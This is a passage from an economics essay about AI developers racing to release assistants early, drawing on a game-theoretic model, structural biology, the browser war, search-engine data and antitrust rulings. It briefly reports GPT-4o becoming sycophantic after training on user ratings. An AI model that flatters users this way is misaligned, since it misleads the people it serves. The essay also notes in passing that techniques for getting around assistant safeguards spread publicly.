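"Too much waiting" also means more waiting than is best for the firms' joint profit. In the example with 12.5% danger, suppose again that users gain as much as the firms and that an unsafe product causes damage of 30. Society would lose 0.25 if both firms released early and gain 0.4 if both waited, so the firms' reluctance to go first would protect everyone else.

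Letting a rival release first only helps a developer learn if the rival's failures become known. In the model, everyone learns whether a released product is safe, but test results stay private. Real failures are often less visible, though OpenAI's published account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update gave competitors a chance to learn from the mistake without repeating it. Even so, a developer that thinks being first is worth a great deal won't delay its own release to see whether its rival's fails.

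### What the model leaves out

Choi and colleagues treat the chance that a product is unsafe as fixed. Real developers can lower it by hiring more safety researchers or giving them more computing power, so competition may affect how much they spend on safety as well as when they release.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, studies this choice. In its model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do about as wide a range of things as people can. When the market is above a certain size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on how dangerous it is depends on whether the market is above or below that size. So giving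 developers more money doesn't reliably make AGI safer, even when they are free to spend it on safety.

Price competition is also missing from the main model, where two firms share the same profit that one would earn alone. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues let competition reduce profits slightly. This makes early release less attractive, but it reduces the firms' joint reason to release early by more than it reduces each firm's wish to get ahead of the other. Where a race was already possible, it becomes possible over a wider range of conditions. (A race driven by the fear of missing out may become more or less likely.)

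The two firms in the model are identical, but real developers differ in how seriously they take the risks. Choi and colleagues mention Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded because they were unhappy with OpenAI's approach to safety. They also quote Mrinank Sharma, a former Anthropic safety researcher, who wrote on leaving in February 2026 that the organisation constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most".

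In the example, with k at 0.8 and perfect tests, a firm that expected to pay more than about 14 for an unsafe product, instead of 10, would wait even if its rival released. But the rival would still release, and it would now serve the whole market. Since the rival's product is just as likely to be unsafe as the cautious firm's, the expected harm in the first period would be the same. In this model, one firm's caution reduces harm only if it persuades the other to wait, or if the cautious firm's product would have been the more dangerous one.

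A less obvious assumption is that a firm with half the customers does half the harm. That is reasonable for harms like bad medical advice, but less so if one criminal with access to either assistant could cause the whole disaster. Suppose instead that each firm with an unsafe product had to pay the full 10, however small its market share. With k at 0.8, a firm would still release early if it expected its rival to wait. But if the rival released, following it would lose 0.08, while waiting would earn 0.22, so only one of them would release early. The fear of missing out is strong in the original model partly because two firms that both release unsafe products split the cost of the harm.

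The model's most important omission is probably irreversible harm. In the model, an unsafe product reveals itself at once and the firm can withdraw it, which is why release works so well as an experiment. Choi and colleagues note that this information is worth nothing if the firm can't withdraw the product. In the single-firm example, releasing now would then be worth −0.2 instead of 0.8, because the firm would pay for the harm in both periods. This should discourage a firm from releasing something it can't take back, such as open model weights, but only if it pays for the damage.

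Slow harms cause a different problem. If an assistant takes two years to make some of its users dependent on it, the assistant will look safe after six months, and a rival that has been watching will also wrongly conclude that it is safe.

### Evidence from structural biology

A theoretical model can show that racing might make products worse, but not by how much. The size of the effect is hard to measure in most industries because products have no common quality score and nobody knows which ones their makers rushed.

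*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Nearly all teams deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how detailed each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. The archive also records dates, so researchers can see when two teams were working on the same protein and how long each spent on part of the work.

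Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. They used facts known in advance, such as the organism a protein came from and how many papers already mentioned it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

The more promising proteins were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, but the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to take an average structure down to about the 24th percentile if scores follow a bell curve.

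Even if important proteins are harder to solve, that seems to explain little of the gap. When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which predicts difficulty well, the gap shrank by only a tenth. They also found the pattern among individual scientists' projects, so it isn't just that careless people choose famous proteins.

Hill and Stein's best test uses a group of scientists with less reason to race. Publicly funded "structural genomics" teams aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. If important proteins were harder to solve, these teams should have struggled with them too. The quality of their structures did fall on the more promising proteins, but by much less than other scientists' did. The difference between the two groups suggests that competition lowered quality by about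 0.4 standard deviations and cut more than four months from the work. Hill and Stein regard 0.4 as a cautious estimate, since the publicly funded teams may have raced somewhat too.

They also ran a survey experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project with promising early results. Some read that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that there was almost certainly no rival. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the rest. They also planned slightly fewer checks, with a drop of 3.4% overall and 5% to 10% for repeating or adding experiments. People may not like to admit that they would skip checks, so the real effect could be larger. A survey of more than 8,000 researchers found similar reactions to competition in most of the other sciences it covered.

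Other teams later replaced many of the poor structures with better ones, closing about three-quarters of the gap in quality. But they usually had to run a new experiment, at roughly $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The lowest figure counts only the repeated structures that clearly improved on the original, while the highest counts all of them. The first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to appear, which can delay drug design and other research that depends on a good structure.

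### How far the evidence carries over

Hill and Stein list three conditions for the same effects to appear in another field. Competitors must agree on which projects are valuable, there must be a penalty for coming second, and more time must produce better work. AI assistants seem to meet the first condition easily and probably meet the third, at least for faults that developers can find by steady testing. Extra months may do little for faults that nobody knows how to look for.

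The second condition depends on k, which is uncertain for assistants. But people can hurry even when coming second isn't ruinous. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that the losers of these races were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and that the winners got more of the attention but by no means all of it. Scientists still cut months from their work. This fits the example above, in which a first-mover share of 62% was enough to make both firms release early.

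Other differences make it unwise to apply the numbers directly to AI assistants. A poor protein structure isn't dangerous in the way that an assistant helping a criminal is, so a fall in quality of 0.4 standard deviations can't be translated into a rise in harm. Structural biologists also keep their work secret and rarely know how far their rivals have got. AI developers can at least see what their rivals have released, which might calm or alarm them.

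Many of an assistant's faults are also much easier to fix than a flawed protein structure, so racing should do less lasting damage with assistants than it did in biology. The difference is smaller for faults that retraining hides without removing, since a developer might have to go back to an early stage of training to get rid of them.

In the early days of structural biology, researchers had a custom for preventing these races. A team that had managed to grow crystals of a protein, often the hardest step, would announce it, and others usually left that team alone to finish, so it could take its time. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals have since tried to reduce the penalty for coming second by promising to treat a paper the same way even if a rival has just published the same result. In the model's terms, they are trying to bring k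 closer to one half.

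## Browsers: what distribution did to an early lead

The first-mover share, k, is hard to measure because firms rarely publish what they know about their own markets. Web browsers are an exception because the US government sued Microsoft in 1998 over how it had promoted its browser, Internet Explorer, against Netscape Navigator. The trial made public years of internal emails, surveys and forecasts, which show how Netscape lost a lead of more than 75 percentage points in under three years.

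### How Netscape lost its lead

Mosaic came out in 1993, before Netscape's browser, and was the most common browser until the end of 1994, according to *The rise of Chrome*. Netscape released Navigator 1.0 that December, and within four months three-quarters of internet users had adopted it, as Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026) write in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*. One reason was that it displayed a page's text while the images were still loading.

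Microsoft was late to browsers and had only five or six developers working on one in early 1995. In a memo that May, Bill Gates told his executives that the company needed a decent browser, but that this alone wouldn't get people to leave Netscape. The first version of Internet Explorer, released in July, was clearly worse than Netscape's Navigator. Microsoft then spent more than $100 million a year on development. Version 3, released in August 1996, was nearly as good as Navigator, and by the time version 4 appeared in late 1997, reviewers were about evenly divided between the two.

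| Share of browser use | Navigator | Internet Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | over 80% | about 5% |
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% |
| January 1998 | 62% | 36% |
| November 1998 | 45% | 49.5% |

The 1996 figures are Microsoft's estimates. The others come from AdKnowledge, a company that recorded which browsers loaded the advertisements it delivered. Cox (1998), in *AdKnowledge*, reported the crossover that November. Microsoft's economic witness at the trial preferred a survey in which Navigator stayed at about 55% during 1997 while Internet Explorer took users from smaller browsers. The judge gave the survey no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions and Microsoft hadn't relied on such figures in its planning. By early 1998, Microsoft was forecasting that Internet Explorer would have a 60% to 68% share in early 2001.

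Quality explains part of this. Internet Explorer gained little while it was obviously inferior, and its growth sped up after version 3, months before version 4 became the first to beat Navigator in a significant number of reviews. Users were moving to a browser that was about as good as the better-known Navigator, so something other than quality must have decided their choice.

Most people used whatever browser came with their computer or from their internet provider, rather than comparing the available ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Microsoft*, which sets out the government's side of the case, quotes a March 1997 Microsoft email saying that only 30% of internet users had ever downloaded a new browser. Microsoft made sure that people were given Internet Explorer. It included the browser with Windows at no extra charge, stopped computer makers from hiding it, and gave discounts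 on Windows to those that promoted it. It also paid AOL, then a very large internet provider, a bounty for each subscriber who moved from Navigator to Internet Explorer.

Netscape couldn't match this because it needed income from its browser to fund its development, whereas Microsoft earned its money elsewhere. Chan and colleagues quote Gates as saying that Microsoft's business would work even if all internet software were free, because "We are still selling operating systems."

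### Why the lead was worth less than it looked

The browser market had network effects and seemed about to settle on Navigator, but it settled on Internet Explorer instead. *Standard setting in markets* (Bresnahan and Yin, 2009) attributes this to distribution combined with fast growth in the number of people going online. New users had no browser to switch away from, so Navigator's popularity with existing users did little to keep them from choosing Internet Explorer.

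A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there were 100 users in early 1996, 80 on Navigator and 5 on Internet Explorer, and another 300 came online over the next two and a half years. Suppose also that none of the original users switched, and that 62% of the new ones used Internet Explorer and 38% used Navigator, the split Microsoft measured in the six months to February 1998. Navigator would then have 194 of the 400 users and Internet Explorer 191. That is close to the real shares in the second half of 1998, even though nobody in the example abandoned Navigator.

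A firm that leads a small, fast-growing market therefore has a strong position only if it can also reach future users.

Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choice*, tested whether distribution or technical progress had more influence on which brand of browser people used and whether they moved to its newest version. Version choice helps separate the two influences because loyalty to a competitor doesn't hold back people who stay with one brand, and they have little reason not to want a better version that is free. If technical progress were the main influence, a good new version should spread quickly whether or not it came with new computers.

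A later paper by Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin describes a variation on their regressions. It models the newest version's share among users of its brand, expressed as the logarithm of the odds (a share of 40% means odds of 40 to 60). The explanatory variables are which version it is, how long it has been out, and how widely computers and internet providers carried it. The version's coefficient measures how attractive it is after accounting for time and distribution. Bresnahan and Yin could then compare the effect of a better browser with the effect of better distribution, and they found that distribution had the larger effect on both decisions.

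The result for brands is harder to interpret than the result for versions, because Microsoft was improving its browser and its distribution at about the same time. The result is also consistent with quality having mattered. Microsoft's managers believed that distribution would achieve little until their browser was nearly as good as Navigator, and the market shares before version 3 support this view.

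That later paper, an unfinished draft titled *Information Acquisition and Consumer Choice* (Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin, 2011), examines why people keep the default. They might find downloading a nuisance, see little difference between the products, or not know what else is available. The data came from surveys of internet users in the late 1990s, which also recorded the browser each person was actually using. Of 5,556 people using Internet Explorer on Windows, 40% had the newest version. Among those asked whether they had it, only 56% answered correctly. Bresnahan and colleagues estimated a model of how people learn about new products and concluded that lack of information mattered far more than either of the other explanations.

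This makes the finding more relevant today, because people won't install a better product they don't know about, even on a fast connection. If slow modems had been the main obstacle, defaults would have lost most of their power once people could install an app in seconds.

### What the weak versions bought Microsoft

Internet Explorer's success is weak evidence that releasing a poor first version works, because almost all of its growth came after it was no longer a bad browser. After two versions and about six months, it had around 5% of the market. When version 3 came out, Microsoft (1996) announced that people had downloaded it more than a million times in a week, and that downloads of the English version alone were already double the total for version 2.

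The early versions may still have gained Microsoft some time. Microsoft most feared that developers would write programs for Navigator instead of Windows, which would make Windows less necessary. According to a book by Michael Cusumano and David Yoffie, which the Department of Justice cites, Gates thought Microsoft could prevent this without beating Netscape at first. It only had to persuade website developers to wait for a clear winner before committing themselves. He thought a 30% share would be enough, and that Microsoft would then eventually win.

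Internet Explorer passed a 30% share during 1997, well after version 3, so the weak early versions can't explain that growth. At most, they showed developers that Microsoft was serious. They also gave its programmers some practice and established the browser on new Windows computers, which came with the latest version from the beginning. In the release inequality, these gains belong to L, what the firm learns from use, and to a small part of A, the later profit from being ahead. The early versions did little harm, because few people used them and those who disliked them could use Navigator.

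Netscape's early release may have been the better choice, even though Netscape lost. It sold browsers for a few years, became famous, and in November 1998 agreed to a takeover by AOL for shares then worth about $4.2 billion. If it had waited until Microsoft was ready, it would have had to compete from the start with a free browser that came with the computer. Netscape ended up with less than half the market, which shows that Microsoft's advantages were larger, not that Netscape gained nothing by being early.

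### The bill for neglecting security

Microsoft soon added the features missing from the first versions, and their absence did little harm. Its neglect of security was more harmful, but the company didn't suffer the consequences until much later.

Once Netscape was no longer a threat, Microsoft had little reason to keep improving its browser. It released version 6 in August 2001 and did not release the next major version until October 2006. In between, attackers found one flaw after another in a program that ran on most of the world's personal computers and was closely tied to their operating system. In January 2002, after a year in which several worms had spread through Microsoft's products, Gates sent all employees a memo telling them to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Anderson's analysis of software markets would predict roughly this order of events, with a vendor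 neglecting security while it fights for a market and taking it up after winning.

Internet Explorer remained unsafe for some time after the memo. In June 2004, the US government's computer emergency team listed switching to another browser as one way to protect against a new attack. Mozilla launched Firefox that year, Google followed with Chrome in 2008, and Chrome overtook Internet Explorer in about 2012, according to Chan and colleagues.

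Other causes probably contributed more to this loss than poor security did. Chan and colleagues credit Chrome's speed and its suitability for modern web applications. *The rise of Chrome* reports a survey of 254 users, who tended to give more importance to the features that Chrome had introduced before its competitors did. The paper finds Chrome's rise consistent with technical superiority, though it can't rule out a large effect from Google's brand and marketing. Poor security gave some people a reason to look for another browser, but nobody has measured how many left because of it.

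Even if Microsoft had expected to lose its lead because of poor security, that would not have influenced it much in 1996. A company that discounts future profit by 10% a year values a dollar lost 16 years later at about 22 cents. Most of the executives who made the original decisions will also have left by then. The people whose computers were damaged bore most of the cost of the attacks.

Chrome's success also limits what one can conclude from Bresnahan and Yin. Very large numbers of people did eventually replace the browser that came with Windows. But it took a clearly better product from one of the best-known companies on the internet, which could advertise it to people already using its search engine. A small firm with an equally good browser would have found it much harder to get people to switch.

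### Whether Microsoft's methods were unusual

The trial judge found that Microsoft could not have overtaken Netscape so quickly by improving its browser alone. He thought including the browser with Windows had probably helped, but did not stop computer makers from supplying Navigator too. He attributed much of Microsoft's gain to the restrictions and payments. In 2001, an appeals court upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems, but threw out his order to split the company in two.

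In *The Microsoft Case*, the economist Benjamin Klein (2001) read the same events as mostly ordinary competition. Microsoft had given the browser away, built it into Windows and paid online services for exclusive distribution. Klein argued that consumers had gained a great deal from these decisions, and that the real issue was whether Microsoft had abused its existing power in competing this way. His analysis counted against severe limits on the company. Firms in many industries pay for good placement, as food manufacturers pay supermarkets for shelf space, and customers often benefit when a product comes free with something they were buying anyway.

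Klein is right that most users were better off with a free browser than a paid one, at least in the short run. The judge accepted that Microsoft might have given its browser away even if it had not wanted to protect Windows. But giving a product away can also drive out the competitor that would have kept its maker improving it, and Internet Explorer's five years without a major new version suggest that this hurt users.

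The two readings have different implications for early release in later markets. If ordinary bundling was enough to defeat Netscape, any company with a popular platform can expect to recover from a late start, and competition law will do little about it. If Microsoft needed the restrictions, a newcomer that can rely on courts or regulators to keep distribution open has less to fear from being level with a large rival. Bresnahan and Yin's finding doesn't settle this, because "distribution" in the browser market included both the bundling and the deals that kept Navigator out.

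### Assistants that come with something else

Large companies now distribute assistants in much the same way. Chan and colleagues note that Google has built Gemini into its search engine, Android phones, Chrome browser and office software, while Microsoft has put its Copilot assistant into Windows and Office. OpenAI had no such products when it released ChatGPT and had to attract users directly.

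A company that owns the distribution has less reason to hurry than a newcomer. When two firms share a market, every customer one gains by being early is a customer the other loses, but the company with distribution has a better chance of getting that customer back. It can add an assistant to hundreds of millions of phones with a software update, and it gets another chance whenever someone buys a new phone. A newcomer has to win its users one by one, and their habits may be its only protection when the larger firm arrives.

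The two firms also differ in how they earn money and what they stand to lose. A newcomer may have no income until its product is on sale, while the owner of a phone or office business continues to sell phones or office software. The owner also has a reputation that a bad assistant could damage, and enough assets to pay victims who sue. In the inequality, its E and A are usually smaller and its s is larger. Here is an invented example, in millions of dollars, in which waiting six months would prevent the same $300 million of harm for either firm:

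| | Newcomer | Owner of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Profit earned sooner (E) | 40 | 10 |
| Later profit from being ahead (A) | 60 | 20 |
| Value of learning from use (L) | 10 | 10 |
| Total gain from releasing now | 110 | 40 |
| Share of the harm it pays for (s) | 20% | 30% |
| Cost of the harm to the firm | 60 | 90 |
| More profitable choice | Release now | Wait |

The owner will not always be willing to wait. A can be enormous if the owner's existing business depends on the outcome, as Microsoft's did once Navigator threatened Windows. Google faced a similar threat after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because people might ask a chatbot questions instead of using its search engine. Its managers reportedly declared a "code red". In February 2023, shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell sharply after Google's own chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. Google opened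 Bard to the public the following month.

Bard, like the first versions of Internet Explorer, initially attracted far fewer users than its rival. Google did better after it improved the product, renamed it Gemini and spread it across its other services. In both cases, distribution helped a company catch up once its product was good enough, but didn't rescue a product that users could see was worse. This should encourage companies that control distribution to wait until their assistants are good in ways that users notice. But an assistant can match its rivals in speed and fluency while being worse at refusing to help a criminal, and default placement will spread it just as well.

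A flawed assistant may also do more harm when an owner releases it than when a newcomer does. Default placement brings in people who never decided to use an assistant and have read nothing about its faults. In the survey, 44% of browser users couldn't say correctly whether their version was up to date, so many people probably don't know which tasks the assistant in their email program does badly.

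Chan and colleagues list three differences that make them doubt that the browser war will simply repeat itself:

- An extra browser user costs almost nothing, but an assistant uses computing power for every request. Giving one away is therefore expensive, which favours companies that have other income or, like Google, design their own chips and run their own data centres.
- Most people used a single browser, whereas many use several assistants for different tasks, so a default takes away less of a rival's business.
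- AI improves in quick cycles, and skilled researchers move between firms, so a leader finds it harder to stay ahead.

The cost of computing strengthens the large firms' position, while the other two differences weaken it. Multi-homing probably matters most for the decision to release early. A user who has two assistants can try a third later, so a developer that arrives late hasn't necessarily lost that user. Businesses are less flexible because they build an assistant into their systems and train their employees to use it. A developer may therefore gain more from reaching businesses early than from reaching the public early, even though businesses are better at testing what they buy.

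### The dispute over WhatsApp

Meta owns WhatsApp, one of the world's most popular messaging services, and offers its own assistant, Meta AI, inside it. Other developers had also offered assistants there through WhatsApp's service for businesses. Meta then changed its terms in a way that kept those rivals out, leaving Meta AI as the only assistant available. When the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, started an investigation, Meta offered to let the others back in for a fee.

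On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI chatbots while its investigation continued, as Kelvin Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said that Meta's fee was too high for competitors to sustain and that damage in such a fast-moving market could force companies out before a normal investigation ended. Meta had five working days to comply, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026), and had to return to the terms in force before October 2025, according to the Irish Sun's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access*. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual revenue.

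Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a service that many European businesses pay for. This is a fair reason not to describe the dispute as a giant against small startups, but small developers that depend on WhatsApp to reach users have more to lose than OpenAI does.

The Commission has since published its full decision. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises the arguments the Commission rejected: that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had given them meaningful access again. The order doesn't decide whether Meta broke the law. It lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first, and the investigation has no deadline.

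Open access to WhatsApp would affect the timing of releases in opposite ways for Meta and its rivals. A developer that expects Meta to shut it out has a reason to release quickly and gain as many users as it can first. If the Commission can guarantee access for three years, that developer can use some of the time for testing. But Meta would have more reason to hurry, because WhatsApp users could try a rival's assistant without leaving the app.

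## Search engines: how much a service learns from its users

Google came late to web search. When Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded it in 1998, Yahoo had offered a directory of websites since 1994, AltaVista had searched the full text of web pages since 1995, and several other services were competing with them. None of the earlier firms kept its lead. But Google stayed ahead for about two decades, much longer than Netscape did, and in 2020 it still handled nearly 90% of US searches.

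A popular explanation is that Google learns from its users. If that is right, AI developers have a reason to release early, because the first firm on the market starts learning first. The term L in the release inequality represents what a firm learns from use. If those lessons also help the firm attract people who would otherwise have chosen a rival, they add to A, the later profit from having been ahead.

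### Ranking, data and defaults

Google overtook other search engines mainly because it ranked pages better. Its PageRank method treated a link to a page as a vote for it, and gave more weight to votes from pages that had received many themselves. A cheat could repeat a word a hundred times on a page, but couldn't easily persuade respected websites to link to it. The links were on the public web, so Google didn't need many users to rank pages well.

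Google kept its lead in search even though other firms could copy the idea behind its search engine. According to *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, competitors understood the technology well, and Google kept its users through better execution, continuous innovation and network effects.

Data from searches may have helped. If people who search for a phrase keep skipping the first result and clicking the third, the engine can move the third result up for everyone. One internal Google document traced the company's "magic" to its "two-way dialogue with users".

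Google also pays about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android phones, as Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) note in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. Such contracts covered about half of all American searches, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025). Another 20% came through copies of Google's own browser, Chrome, that people had downloaded themselves.

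These causes are hard to separate because they strengthen each other. More searches bring in more advertising revenue, which Google can spend on keeping the default positions that bring in more searches. Chen and Schwartz, in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, point out that the outcome of bidding for a default depends on how much money each firm can make from it. A firm can therefore win without having the better product.

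### Two kinds of learning

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the data feedback loop. In across-user learning, data from some customers improve the product for all of them, as when Google Maps uses one driver's delay to warn the next. In within-user learning, the product adapts to one person, as when a smart thermostat learns when its owner gets up.

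Across-user learning helps a firm win people who have never tried its product. Within-user learning doesn't, but it makes existing customers harder to lure away, so an assistant's memory of its user can act as a switching cost. In a young market where most future customers haven't chosen a product yet, a firm mostly needs across-user learning to turn an early release into a lasting lead.

Hagiu and Wright model two firms that compete repeatedly for customers. Each product has a basic value, plus an extra value that grows with past use until there is nothing more to learn. Suppose the established firm's product has a basic value of 10 and can gain up to 3 from data, while a newcomer's has a basic value of 9 and can gain up to 5. The newcomer starts behind but could end up ahead, 14 to 13. If it cares enough about future profit, it may be able to sell below cost until it catches up. So having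 more data doesn't always protect a firm from a rival whose product can improve more with data.

Early release is another way to learn the same lessons, but users bear part of the burden by putting up with the faults. In the simplest versions of Hagiu and Wright's model, competition for data leads to the best outcome for society, even when both firms sell below cost. But customers in the model know exactly what they are getting and nobody else is harmed, so this result doesn't justify releasing an unsafe assistant.

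When a service learns in both ways, a network effect can arise even if the product is free and switching is effortless. People who expect a search engine to adapt to them have a reason to settle on one, and they will want the one that most others choose, because it will improve fastest. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this effect.

### How fast the benefit fades

Suppose that a service's error rate is proportional to n^−0.1, where n is the number of queries it has learned from. Doubling n multiplies errors by 2^−0.1, or 0.933, so it removes about 7% of them. If the service makes 100 errors per 1,000 queries after its first million queries, it improves as follows:

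| Queries so far | Errors per 1,000 queries | Reduction from the next million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 6.7 |
| 10 million | 79 | 0.75 |
| 100 million | 63 | 0.06 |
| 1 billion | 50 | 0.005 |

The service needs about a thousand times as many queries to halve its errors. The second million queries reduce errors more than a thousand times as much as the million that follow the first billion.

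The advantage from a head start also shrinks over time. Suppose one firm releases six months before its rival, and both then receive the same number of queries each month. A month after the rival's launch, the leader has seven times as much data and makes 18% fewer errors. After six months, it has twice as much data and makes 7% fewer errors, and after five years the difference in errors is only 1%. If the leader instead keeps 80% of the market, it will always have about four times as much data or more, and make at least 13% fewer errors. In this example, a data loop adds to a lead in users but can't by itself turn a few months' head start into a lasting advantage.

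The exponent is invented, and a single curve hides differences between queries. Google has little left to learn about what people want when they type "facebook", but it may see an obscure medical question only once a year. An analysis presented at the search trial looked at 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Bing in one week. Of these, 93% were typed only into Google and 4.8% only into Bing.

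### What researchers have measured

Allcott and colleagues used Bing's records to estimate how much it learns from searches. They randomly sampled 43,991 search terms that Bing had not seen in the previous year, then tracked how often people clicked on the top result over the next year. People who search for breaking news may click for different reasons from those who look it up a month later, so the researchers counted only the changes in clicks that they could predict from which result Bing put first.

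Allcott and colleagues found that each doubling of the searches for a term raised the click rate by about half a percentage point. They estimate that Bing's average click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had Google's data. Two earlier studies also measured the effect. Di He and others (2017) found a gain of about 2 points when searches for a term went from 300 to 1,900, where Allcott and colleagues' estimates imply 1.5. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found a gain of 3 to 5 points between the first search and the 5,000th, where Allcott and colleagues' estimates imply 6.1. All three studies found that more searches raise the click rate, but by a fairly small amount.

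A loop also needs people to move to the better product. Allcott and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with American desktop users in spring 2024. Of these users, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and the 1,461 who met the conditions and stayed for two months made up the final sample. About 96% of the participants used Google at the start.

| What the researchers did with Google users | What happened |
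|---|---|
| Asked them to choose a default search engine | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 58% switched, and 33% of those then chose to stay |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and 46% of those were still using Bing two months later |

Many people who tried Bing had a higher opinion of it afterwards. Others kept it because they didn't get around to switching back. Of those in the two-day group who kept Bing and answered a final survey, 42% said they had forgotten or been too lazy to change, while 38% said they preferred it.

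For some people paid to try Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on every page. They noticed that the results were worse and rated Bing lower, but Bing's market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could have been chance, though the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. This weakens the case for a powerful data loop, since better results may bring in few new users. It also suggests that a firm may lose few customers over faults they can see, which would lower s, the share of the harm that the firm bears.

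Allcott and colleagues then simulated several policies. Giving Bing all of Google's search and click data left Google's share at 88.9%. Making Bing the default in every browser cut Google's share by 39 percentage points, but cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people got a search engine they liked much less. With no switching costs, no inattention and accurate beliefs about quality, Google would still have had 76% of the market. By these estimates, Google leads mostly because people really do prefer it, and defaults and unfamiliarity with Bing explain much more of its remaining lead than data does.

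The researchers call their data-sharing analysis speculative, and the study covers only desktop computers and two well-established products. Microsoft supplied the Bing records. Three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had done litigation consulting for Google.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia gave data more weight. One of Google's main ranking systems uses 13 months of clicks, an amount Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. Witnesses from Bing and DuckDuckGo said their search engines struggled with queries that were rare, local or about recent events. Both views may be right, because more data can help only a little on average but a lot on the queries where a poor answer drives people away. But the trial record shows that better methods can replace data. Google trained a newer ranking model, RankEmbed, on a hundredth of the data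 that earlier models used, and it produced better results.

### The remedies in the search case

The US government and a group of states sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through exclusive contracts. His September 2025 remedies ruling covers AI assistants as well as search engines, although assistants had hardly come up when he first heard the case. He reasoned that assistants answer many of the same questions as search engines and could threaten Google's position. An Apple executive had testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of AI assistants.

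The ruling bars Google from making exclusive deals for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google can't require phone makers to take Gemini to get its app store, or stop them from also offering a rival's assistant. It can still pay for placement, but can't make those payments depend on keeping its products in place for more than a year. Mehta refused to ban payments altogether because that could badly hurt the companies that receive them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*, the remedies therefore won't meaningfully address the conduct at the centre of the case.

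Google must also share some data with qualified competitors. They get one copy of certain information from its index of the web, and at least two releases of data on what people searched for, which results they saw and what they clicked. Google doesn't have to share the ranking models it built from these data. It must remove information that could identify people, which may leave little useful data. When Google released search data under a European law, its privacy filters removed 99% of queries.

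Mehta did not make Google share the data it uses to train Gemini, and his reasons suggest that two decades of search data have given Google little advantage in building a chatbot. A Google witness said the company had considered using search clicks in the first stage of Gemini's training but decided the benefit didn't justify it. Google does use some search data later in training, to adapt its models to writing summaries for its results pages. But the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Google's huge lead in search data made its AI products better than rival products.

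In December 2025, the US District Court for the District of Columbia entered a final judgment that lasts six years. It covers AI products if one of their main functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics using public information. Competitors that want the data must show every year that they still plan to compete, which Judge Mehta expected to be easy for Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI.

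For AI developers, the limits on contracts probably matter more than the data. If Google can't use a contract to keep rival assistants off a phone for years, a developer that releases six months later can still get its assistant onto that phone, so it loses less by waiting.

### What developers learn from use

A click quickly gives a search engine a fairly clear sign of whether a result was useful. The end of a conversation with an assistant is usually harder to interpret, since a user who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up. Asoni and colleagues argue that this complexity makes it hard to build a system that improves itself from use as efficiently as search engines do. Choi and colleagues are less doubtful, noting that users' prompts, corrections and preferences can help developers adjust a model after its main training, especially for specialised tasks and unusual requests.

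The value of these data depends on what they record. Ratings are plentiful, but they measure what people like, and OpenAI's use of them helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Developers learn more from failed tasks, particularly when a computer can confirm the failure. If a program the assistant wrote won't run, or the user deletes half of the code, the developer learns what went wrong on a task its own testers might never have thought of.

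Attempts at misuse are harder to reproduce in a laboratory. A developer can hire people to attack its model, but criminals are more numerous, have different aims and share their tricks. Ordinary users are also unpredictable. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Some of these lessons help a firm compete more than others. A developer can keep its records of failed tasks private and use them to build a better product. But ways of getting around an assistant's safeguards often become public, so rivals can learn from them without releasing anything themselves.

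### The case for learning by release

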